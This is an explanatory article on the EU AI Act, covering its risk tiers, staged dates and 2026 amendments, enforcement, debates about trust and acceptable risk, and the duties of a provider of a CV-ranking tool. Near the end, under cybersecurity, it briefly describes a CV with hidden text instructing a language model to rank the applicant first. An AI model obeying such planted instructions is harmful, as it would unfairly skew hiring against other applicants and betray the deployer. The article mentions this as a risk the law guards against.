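# The EU AI Act on trust, transparency and the societal impact of AI

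## What the AI Act is and how it sorts AI by risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of uses, sets conditions for the sale and use of others, and leaves most AI systems alone. Its duties fall on the organisations that develop AI and on those that use it in their work. Because it is a regulation, it binds them directly in every member state without having to be copied into national law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages that run to 2028 and, for some older systems, to 2030. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment moved several dates and changed some enforcement arrangements, so earlier accounts of the Act are often wrong on both.

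The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. According to europeansources.info, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, and they struck a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act was published on 12 July and entered into force twenty days later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before either body had settled its position. The 2021 draft sorted AI by what people use it for, but a chatbot like ChatGPT has no single use. The negotiators responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models, so the finished Act sorts AI in two ways.

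### A market law that also protects rights

The EU adopted the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows it to harmonise national rules so that goods and services can cross borders freely. A few rules on police use of AI rest on the treaty's data-protection article instead. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the numbered explanations at the front of the law, some member states had begun to explore their own AI rules, and diverging rules could have split the market. The Act places duties on companies, but it also generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI unless it explicitly allows them. For example, governments may give workers more protection when employers use AI, or set tighter limits on remote biometric identification.

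The AI Act takes its method from product safety law. Toys, lifts and medical devices are sold in Europe under a common framework in which the maker checks the product against legal requirements, affixes the CE marking and answers to market inspectors afterwards. The Act applies much the same steps to high-risk AI, but its aims are wider than those of a toy-safety law. Article 1, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, lists the working of the internal market, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Product-safety procedures were developed to prevent physical injury, which engineers can test for. Many of the disputes about the Act stem from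 the question of whether these procedures work as well against discrimination or damage to an election.

### Who and what the Act covers

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It may also keep adapting after release. Inference is the main criterion, and the Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A payroll program that applies a fixed tax table is therefore not AI under the Act, while a program that has learned from past hiring how to rank job applications is. Systems that reason from encoded knowledge also count, even if they do not use machine learning.

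The provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. The deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider, the chain is the deployer, and the job applicant is an "affected person". If the chain had built the tool itself, it would hold both roles. A company that repurposes someone else's system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original maker must give the new provider documentation and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

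A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The Act distinguishes models from systems. OpenAI's GPT models are general-purpose AI models, and ChatGPT, the product built on them, is a system.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU as well as inside it. A provider in California or Shenzhen that sells into the EU must comply, and so must providers and deployers abroad if their systems' output is used in the EU. The main exclusions are for AI that serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes and AI developed solely for scientific research. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes is still covered. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or the transparency rules.

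### Risk and the four tiers

Article 3 defines risk as the probability that harm will occur, combined with the severity of that harm, which is the usual definition in safety engineering. The legislators weighed these factors in advance for each use and wrote the results into lists, so nobody estimates a probability and a severity for each new system to find its tier. A system's tier therefore depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

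Article 7 comes closest to setting out a method for assessing risk. It lists the criteria the Commission must consider before adding a use to the high-risk list. Some concern probability, such as how widely people use the system and whether it has already caused harm. Others concern severity, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether it is reversible, and whether those affected can opt out. The Commission must also consider the likely benefits, which the Act's definition of risk leaves out. It can add uses only within the areas already on the list, and adding a new area would require new legislation.

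The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, draws the result as a pyramid with four levels.

The Act's highest risk tier consists of prohibited practices. For example, an employer may not use software to infer employees' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission counts nine such practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The newest ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Conditions narrow several of the bans considerably. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places for purposes such as finding an abducted child, if national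 law permits it and, except in urgent cases, a court or independent authority has authorised it first.

The next category is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. This software is high-risk because employment appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that also includes credit scoring and exam marking. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

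A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database, and the authorities may ask to see the reasoning. This exception does not apply to any system that profiles people, that is, processes personal data automatically to evaluate things like their performance or reliability. A tool that ranks job applicants will usually do this, so it is unlikely to qualify for the exception. A tool that only files incoming applications by document type is more likely to qualify.

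The next tier down consists of systems with transparency duties under Article 50, which covers chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic content. For instance, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect.

All other AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest risk level. The Commission puts most AI systems at or near this level. The Act sets no requirements specific to these systems, though their makers may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. Every provider and deployer must still take some measures to support AI literacy among its staff. Data-protection and consumer law also continue to apply.

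An AI system can fall into more than one tier, although the pyramid suggests that each sits on a single level. It is therefore safer to think of the tiers as sets of duties that can add up. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk because of the scoring, and Article 50 also applies because it converses with people. Its provider must satisfy both sets of rules. A system can also be high-risk under both Annex I and Annex III, in which case the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the assessment procedure set out in the product law.

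The Act covers general-purpose models separately from the risk pyramid, in Chapter V. Their developers have duties regardless of what anyone later builds on the models, and these duties are heavier for the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". If the interview chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer has obligations under Chapter V, the chatbot's maker has obligations as the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer has obligations as its deployer. The chatbot's maker depends on the developer for much of the information it needs, and the amended Act requires them to agree in writing on what information and technical access they will share.

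### What applies from when

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The table shows the schedule as of December 2026, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The grace period for older general-purpose models comes from Article 111, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

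| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; no duties yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; national authorities and penalty rules due |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency under Article 50; Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
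| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material; marking duty reaches content generators already on sale before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply; each member state must have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit |
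| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied must comply |

Everything in the table down to the row for 2 December 2026 is now in force. The requirements for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act, do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

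The dates also matter less for systems already on sale. A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Under the European Union's amending regulation, one lawful sale is enough to cover the whole type and model, so a provider that sells the first copy of a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 may go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. Systems for public authorities are the exception and must comply by August 2030.

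The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who enforces it, and the fines

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that pulls unsafe toys from shops, enforce the rules on most AI systems. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has sole charge of general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it also has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed. The same amendment gave it sole charge of AI systems that are part of, or count as, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

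If a model developer sells its own chatbot, the AI Office supervises it, but a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model. National authorities also supervise some systems even when the same company developed both the system and its model, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They supervise nearly all deployers too. A national authority that suspects an infringement by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that the EU's own institutions use.

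The maximum fines depend on the kind of breach. For a prohibited practice, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those of the high-risk and transparency duties, it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities false or incomplete information, it is €7.5 million or 1%. Small and medium-sized firms face whichever figure is lower. The amendment extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but not for prohibited practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks at most €3 million for breaching a high-risk duty, but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

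The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and ask the provider to withdraw it from the market. It has held these powers only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

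## Trust, trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Article 1 names "trustworthy" AI among the Act's aims, but Article 3, which lists the Act's definitions, does not define the word. In debates about the Act, people use it for three different things. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system, knowing that it may fail. Trustworthiness is the quality that would justify this trust. Acceptable risk is a judgement, usually made by a regulator, that a system fails rarely or mildly enough, given its benefits, for society to allow it. Surveys can measure trust, and tests and audits can measure much of what makes a system trustworthy. These methods cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm people should tolerate in return for a benefit.

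Public trust in an AI system does not always match its trustworthiness. Suppose patients refuse to let a hospital use software that finds fractures in X-rays, although years of testing show that it misses fewer than the radiologists do. The software deserves more trust than it gets, and a regulator could reasonably accept its risks. Now suppose millions of people check their symptoms with a free app because its answers are quick and sound certain, although it regularly misses heart attacks in women. A regulator who went by public trust alone would withdraw the fracture software and leave the app on the market. A system can also pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. An error-prone fracture detector may do so as long as a radiologist checks every image, although nobody should rely on it alone.

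People can trust AI too little or too much. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, describe an experiment in which US residents trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones. They accepted that an algorithm might be quicker and cheaper, but were less willing to bring a case before it. In a global survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, two in three employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes at work. More trust is therefore not always better. Laux and colleagues also point out that distrust can be reasonable, for instance among groups that officially approved experts have treated badly in the past.

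### From the 2019 guidelines to the Act

The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered EU policy through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission appointed to advise on its AI strategy. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which had no legal force. The guidelines defined AI as trustworthy if it was lawful, ethical and robust, and broke this definition down into seven requirements.

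A year later the Commission gave the idea an economic purpose. Its 2020 White Paper on AI called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use the technology. The 2021 draft of the Act was meant to create this ecosystem.

The table compares the duties in the final Act with the seven requirements, as summarised in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026). Most of these duties cover only high-risk systems, so they do not apply before December 2027.

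| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Binding: human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Binding: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Binding: data governance; privacy remains mainly a matter for data-protection law |
| Transparency | Binding: documentation, record-keeping and instructions for deployers; separate rules for chatbots and synthetic content |
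| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Partly binding: providers must examine their data for bias; diverse development teams are a matter for voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Largely voluntary: no requirement of its own for high-risk systems |
| Accountability | Binding: quality management, documentation and conformity assessment |

Of the seven principles, societal and environmental well-being has the least binding support in the Act. Recital 27 repeats all seven and encourages developers to follow them, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no duties. Article 95 invites companies to sign voluntary codes on matters such as energy-efficient design. A few provisions are binding, including a requirement that makers of general-purpose models document energy use.

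The gap follows partly from the product-safety method. A conformity assessment examines one product and its intended purpose. The provider of a CV-sorting tool must look for bias in its data, but nobody has to assess how the labour market is affected when most large employers use the same tool. Of the expert group's requirements, the sixth covered effects of this kind.

### The conflation argument

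Laux and colleagues argue that the Commission "conflated" trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They wrote about the 2021 draft of the Act, and mainly about AI in public services, where citizens often cannot switch to another provider.

1. The Commission wants people to trust AI so that they will use it, and this trust ought to be well placed.
2. Under the draft, a high-risk system earns the name "trustworthy" by passing a conformity assessment, which turns on whether its remaining risks are acceptable. The draft bans practices whose risks are unacceptable.
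3. Whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement. The draft leaves most of these judgements to developers, who have a commercial interest in the answer.
4. Whether a system deserves citizens' trust depends on more than its risks at the time of sale. It also depends on how the institution using it behaves, whether anyone answers for its mistakes, and whether outside checks continue over the years.
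5. A developer can therefore find a system's risks acceptable when the system does not deserve citizens' trust. A law that calls the system trustworthy on that basis has merged two different ideas.

The mistake matters because people may trust a system for the wrong reasons. Studies that Laux and colleagues reviewed suggest that people trust automated decisions more when a human takes part. A developer could exploit this by adding a human reviewer who almost never changes the outcome, which would raise trust without improving the system.

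The second and third premises fit the final Act well. Article 9 still requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, during negotiations the Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", while the Parliament wanted the standard to include what is "reasonably" acceptable. The adopted text requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible but sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

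Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give an example of such a figure from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They found no comparable threshold in the Act or any other major AI framework. They propose that a public authority choose the acceptable failure rate and that engineers then test systems against it. This would take the value judgement away from the developer, which answers the third premise. The proposal would be much harder to apply outside physical safety. For example, it is not obvious what an acceptable rate of refusing loans to people because of their ethnicity would mean, or who would be willing to approve one.

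Defenders of the Act have most to say about the fourth premise. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a regime that covers a system's whole life, in which the provider must keep monitoring the system after sale and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. The final Act also gives affected people, who had no defined role in the draft, a right to complain to the authorities and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation. So the charge that the Act treats trustworthiness as something certified once, before sale, is weaker than it was in 2023.

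Defenders can also say that ordinary people need a shortcut, because almost nobody can inspect a credit-scoring model, just as few can inspect a lift. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents risk controls and the CE marking as "proxies of trustworthiness", with public authorities overseeing the process behind them. On this view, judging acceptable risk is how a society with a division of labour gives people grounds for trust. This is a good reply if the people doing the checking are reliable. Laux and colleagues accept that outside review could give laypeople a reason to trust a system. They worry that the outside assessors, known as notified bodies, charge fees to the companies they assess, and that those companies can choose among them. An assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Many high-risk systems will also not go to an outside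 assessor at all.

A more modest defence is that the Act never promised to make anyone trust AI. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, and criticises it for this. "Trustworthy" could then simply mean that a system complies with the law. This reading would clear the Act of confusion, but it would also remove the White Paper's main economic argument, that regulation leads to confidence and confidence leads to use, because there is no particular reason to expect people to respond to a word that only means "compliant".

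The conflation argument holds up mainly on the question of who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Expert judgements that a system's risk is acceptable can be evidence that it deserves trust, but they are weaker evidence when the seller makes them. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* (Solaiman, 2025) adds that trust in healthcare also rests on relationships between patients, providers and regulators, which a focus on risk tends to miss.

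### Whether a machine can deserve trust

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" was a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group, objected in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy, not machines. He considered the phrase a marketing story that suited industry.

The objection rests on a distinction between trust and reliance. Annette Baier, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of trust, illustrated it with Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by them. If Kant had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this view, trust involves counting on someone's goodwill or sense of obligation, and an AI system has neither. It can only be reliable or unreliable, like a bridge. Calling it trustworthy is then a category mistake, and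 a harmful one, because it draws attention away from the people who built the system and can be held to account.

One answer, from another Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary, divides trust in AI into relying on a system to act as expected and trusting its developers not to exploit that reliance. Someone who tells a chatbot about their debts relies on it to get the sums right, and trusts the company not to sell the conversation to lenders. This distinction leaves room for the phrase "trust in AI" but is consistent with most of Metzinger's point.

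Ferrario's more ambitious answer starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust. For Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Ferrario applies this to AI by listing what a system is committed to in its intended use, such as accuracy, fairness or explanations people can act on. The system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets these commitments over time.

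His example is a triage system in an emergency department. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Its accuracy stays stable, but it starts giving the same explanation for different patients. Doctors can no longer use the explanations when they talk to families, and some stop trusting the system. Ferrario's view, unlike a narrow view of reliability, gives them grounds for complaint because accuracy was only one of the commitments, which is also why an accuracy score is a poor measure of trustworthiness.

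However, any commitments about a triage system come from its provider, which made them when it described the system's intended purpose and documented its performance. If the commitments belong to the provider, so does the trustworthiness, and Metzinger is right to look for it there rather than in the machine. The Act fits his view better than its vocabulary suggests, because its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers. "Trustworthy AI" is harmless as shorthand for a reliable system whose makers and users keep their commitments and answer for it when they do not, but the term is misleading when it is used to credit the software alone.

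### Whether regulation raises trust, and trust raises use

The White Paper's economic argument holds only if regulation makes people trust AI more and this trust makes them use it more. Most Europeans do want regulation, according to the newest evidence, a Special Eurobarometer on digital policy published in full in June 2026. Surveys in this series normally interview about a thousand people in each of the larger member states. The European Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80% think AI should be carefully regulated to ensure safety. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) quotes the survey's wording, which endorsed regulation "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints". Only 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible at some risk to safety.

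That question measures demand for regulation rather than trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues asked about trust directly, surveying more than 48,000 people in 47 countries through online panels, with samples that broadly matched each country's population by age, gender and region. When asked "How willing are you to trust AI", about either AI in general or a specific use such as healthcare, 46% answered on the willing side of a seven-point scale. The figure was 39% in advanced economies. Within the EU, it ranged from 25% in Finland, the lowest of all 47 countries, to just over half in Hungary and Spain. Finland also had the highest share who said AI regulation was needed, at 86% compared with 70% overall. Low trust may well be a reason for wanting regulation.

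Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, asked a different question, whether products and services that use AI make people excited or nervous, and found a similar regional pattern. Europeans and North Americans were more likely to be nervous, and people in Asia and Latin America were more likely to be excited. Many people felt both, so nervousness is not simply the opposite of trust.

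The best evidence for the White Paper's argument comes from correlations in the study by Gillespie and colleagues. People who thought existing laws and safeguards adequate were much more likely to trust AI (r = 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who trusted AI were more likely to use it (r = 0.48). In a statistical model that compared several possible influences, a combined measure of faith in safeguards and confidence in the organisations behind AI predicted trust far better than expected benefits or perceived risks did. The study calls these factors "drivers" of trust, but its methodological appendix warns that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" because respondents described themselves at a single point in time.

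The warning should be taken seriously because 83% of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. Their opinions on whether the safeguards were adequate can hardly have been based on the legislation. They may have reflected a general feeling about AI or about institutions, which could produce both trust in AI and a good opinion of the law. Income may also be a factor, since 69% of high earners thought the existing rules sufficient, compared with 28% of low earners, and high earners were also about twice as likely to trust AI.

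The Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar pattern when it asked whether people trust the EU to regulate AI effectively. In Greece, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted it to, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist AfD did, compared with 78% of everyone else. People's answers seem to reflect the views they already hold of AI and the EU, so trust in the regulator and trust in AI would be correlated even if regulation had no effect on either.

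In the Gillespie survey, 84% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. But respondents were predicting their reactions to an attractive hypothetical, and the statement is easy to agree with. Assurance by an independent third party, which Laux and colleagues emphasize, drew the least support of the eight safeguards in the survey, though 74% still agreed. Attempts to build trust have sometimes failed. Laux and colleagues cite the British government's decision to require detailed annual reports on animal experiments, which seems to have increased mistrust of scientists. Their review found only nine empirical studies that closely matched their question about public institutions and AI, and none had participants from the EU.

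Changes over time cast further doubt on the second link, from trust to use. Gillespie and colleagues have comparable figures for five EU countries in 2022 and 2024.

| Country | Willingness to rely on AI, 2022 → 2024 (mean, out of 7) | Employees who use AI at work, 2022 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 4.1 → 4.0 | 53% → 69% |
| Finland | 3.4 → 3.4 | 56% → 57% |
| France | 3.9 → 3.5 | 40% → 57% |
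| Germany | 4.2 → 3.6 | 41% → 50% |
| Netherlands | 4.0 → 3.6 | 31% → 49% |

Use rose in every country, though barely in Finland, but trust did not rise in any of them. Small differences mean little, because the two surveys questioned different people and ChatGPT was released between them. The figures do show that use can grow quickly while trust falls, which counts against the claim that lack of trust held back AI. They don't show that the Act failed to build trust, since it had only just entered into force, hardly anyone had heard of it, and trust might have fallen further without it.

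Surveys differ on how much distrust limits people's use of AI. Among employees worldwide who never use AI at work, 58% said that it was not helpful or necessary for their job, and only 12% said that they did not trust it. Trust played a larger role in the Eurobarometer, where nearly four in ten Europeans said that privacy or data protection concerns kept them from using generative AI more, and 36% named inaccurate information. Better safeguards could plausibly reduce both concerns.

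In Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), businesses most often named a lack of skills as a barrier to using AI (70.3%), followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences. A clear and stable law could reduce that uncertainty and raise adoption without changing anyone's trust in AI, but repeated changes to the law's dates and duties could increase uncertainty and lower adoption.

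## How high-risk systems are to be shown trustworthy

From 2 December 2027, a software firm that wants to sell a supermarket chain a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants will first have to show that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The firm will do nearly all of this itself. It will classify the tool, write the documentation, judge whether the tool complies and affix the CE marking. No outside body has to examine the tool before the supermarket chain uses it.

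### Whether the tool is high-risk

The ranking tool falls under Annex III, like other recruitment software. The exception in Article 6(3), which activeMind.legal reproduces, covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must fit one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format.
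- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating applications.

The exception never covers profiling, and a tool that predicts from a CV how well someone would do a job profiles that person, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. The firm therefore cannot rely on the exception by arguing that its ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision. The rule has a practical reason, because a recruiter with 800 applications may read only the first 30 on the list, in which case the ranking has in effect rejected the other 770.

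A tool that only extracts facts from CVs and drops applicants with less than two years' experience is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a broad view of such tools. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft treats analysing and filtering applications as a single "high-risk continuum" if the analysis may restrict someone's access to a job. A provider could not easily avoid the high-risk classification by splitting its product into one tool that reads CVs and another that filters applicants.

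The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission published the draft only on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The text was still a draft in early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but market inspectors will probably use them as a starting point.

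The 2026 amendment narrowed the other route into the high-risk category, which covers AI that is a safety component of a product. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that stops a lift when it detects a worn cable would still qualify, but software that only shortens waiting times would not.

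### What the provider must produce

The firm's work starts with a risk management system under Article 9, a documented process that continues for as long as the tool is in use. The firm must list the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and predictable misuse, such as a customer applying a ranking built for cashiers to store managers. It must remove or reduce risks through design where it can, control those it cannot remove, and give customers the information and training they need. If a variable penalises career breaks, for example, the firm should drop it if it can, rather than rely on a warning in the manual. The firm must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

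Article 10 sets requirements for data. The firm might train its tool on the chain's past applications and the later performance reviews of the people the chain hired. It must record where the data came from, how it labelled and cleaned them, and what it assumes the data measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The firm must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. For example, if the chain's managers rarely hired people over 50, the tool may learn the same bias.

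Checking for some biases requires sensitive data. The firm cannot easily tell whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group unless it knows the applicants' ethnicity, which data-protection law normally bars it from processing. The Act makes an exception where processing such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved the exception to a new Article 4a, extended it to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk, and let firms use it before the high-risk rules apply.

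Article 11 requires the firm to record this work in a file for the authorities, called the technical documentation. The file describes the tool's design and data, the tests and their results, the risk management system, and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale. The firm must finish the file before selling the tool, keep the file up to date, and store it for ten years. Small firms may use a simplified form.

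Under Article 12, the tool must be able to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace a suspicious result. Useful logs would show which version of the model produced a given ranking and whether a recruiter overrode it. The provider and the supermarket chain must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Article 13 requires instructions for use, written for the chain rather than for applicants. They state the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy, when it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. If the firm tested the tool only on applications in German, the instructions should make that clear to a chain with stores in Poland.

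The firm must also design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14, the chain's recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, disregard a ranking and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. The firm could, for example, hide the score until a recruiter has read the application. The chain must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

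Finally, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Accuracy is hard to establish in hiring because the chain learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how well rejected applicants would have done. Nobody can directly check whether the tool was right to rank those applicants low. If the tool keeps learning from new hires, the firm must also guard against feedback loops, in which the tool treats the results of its earlier rankings as evidence that they were correct. Cybersecurity includes resistance to manipulated inputs, such as a CV with hidden text telling a language model to put the applicant first.

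After the sale, the firm must still collect and analyse data on how the tool performs. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so proven discrimination by the tool could count as one.

### How much of this is specific to AI

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, examined how many of these requirements deal with risks specific to AI. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements, using the law's numbering and words such as "shall" and "may". They then removed statements that gave permission, addressed bodies such as the Commission or imposed no duty of their own, which left 87 requirements.

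Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research independently sorted the requirements into three categories. A requirement was AI-specific if it directly addressed a source of risk particular to AI, such as biased training data. The other two categories covered requirements to run a process and requirements to produce a document. Each rater also gave a confidence level, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the category.

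| Article | Requirements | AI-specific | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10: data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11: technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12: logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13: instructions | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14: human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

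The four raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed least on the AI-specific category, where kappa was 0.61. All four worked at the same institution, and lawyers might have sorted some of the requirements differently.

The two-thirds figure overstates how much of the law is paperwork with no bearing on AI, because the count gives the provider's contact details the same weight as a requirement for representative data. Article 13's list of what the instructions must contain supplies 14 of the 20 documentation requirements, while Article 9 scores zero although it obliges providers to look for every foreseeable risk, including those specific to AI. The Act leaves much of this search to the provider. Schnitzer and colleagues derived 40 AI-specific risk sources from the text, but these did not include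 distribution shift, where the world changes so that a model's training data no longer fit it. For example, a ranking tool trained when jobs were scarce could misjudge applicants in a boom, and under Article 9 its provider would have to identify that risk itself.

### How good is good enough

Article 9 requires the firm to test its tool against thresholds but does not set them. One firm could accept a 5% gap between men's and women's chances of reaching the shortlist, while a competitor accepts 15%. This illustrates Levy and Perl's objection that the Act contains no measurable level of acceptable risk. They propose a statistical method for checking whether a system stays below an officially chosen failure rate.

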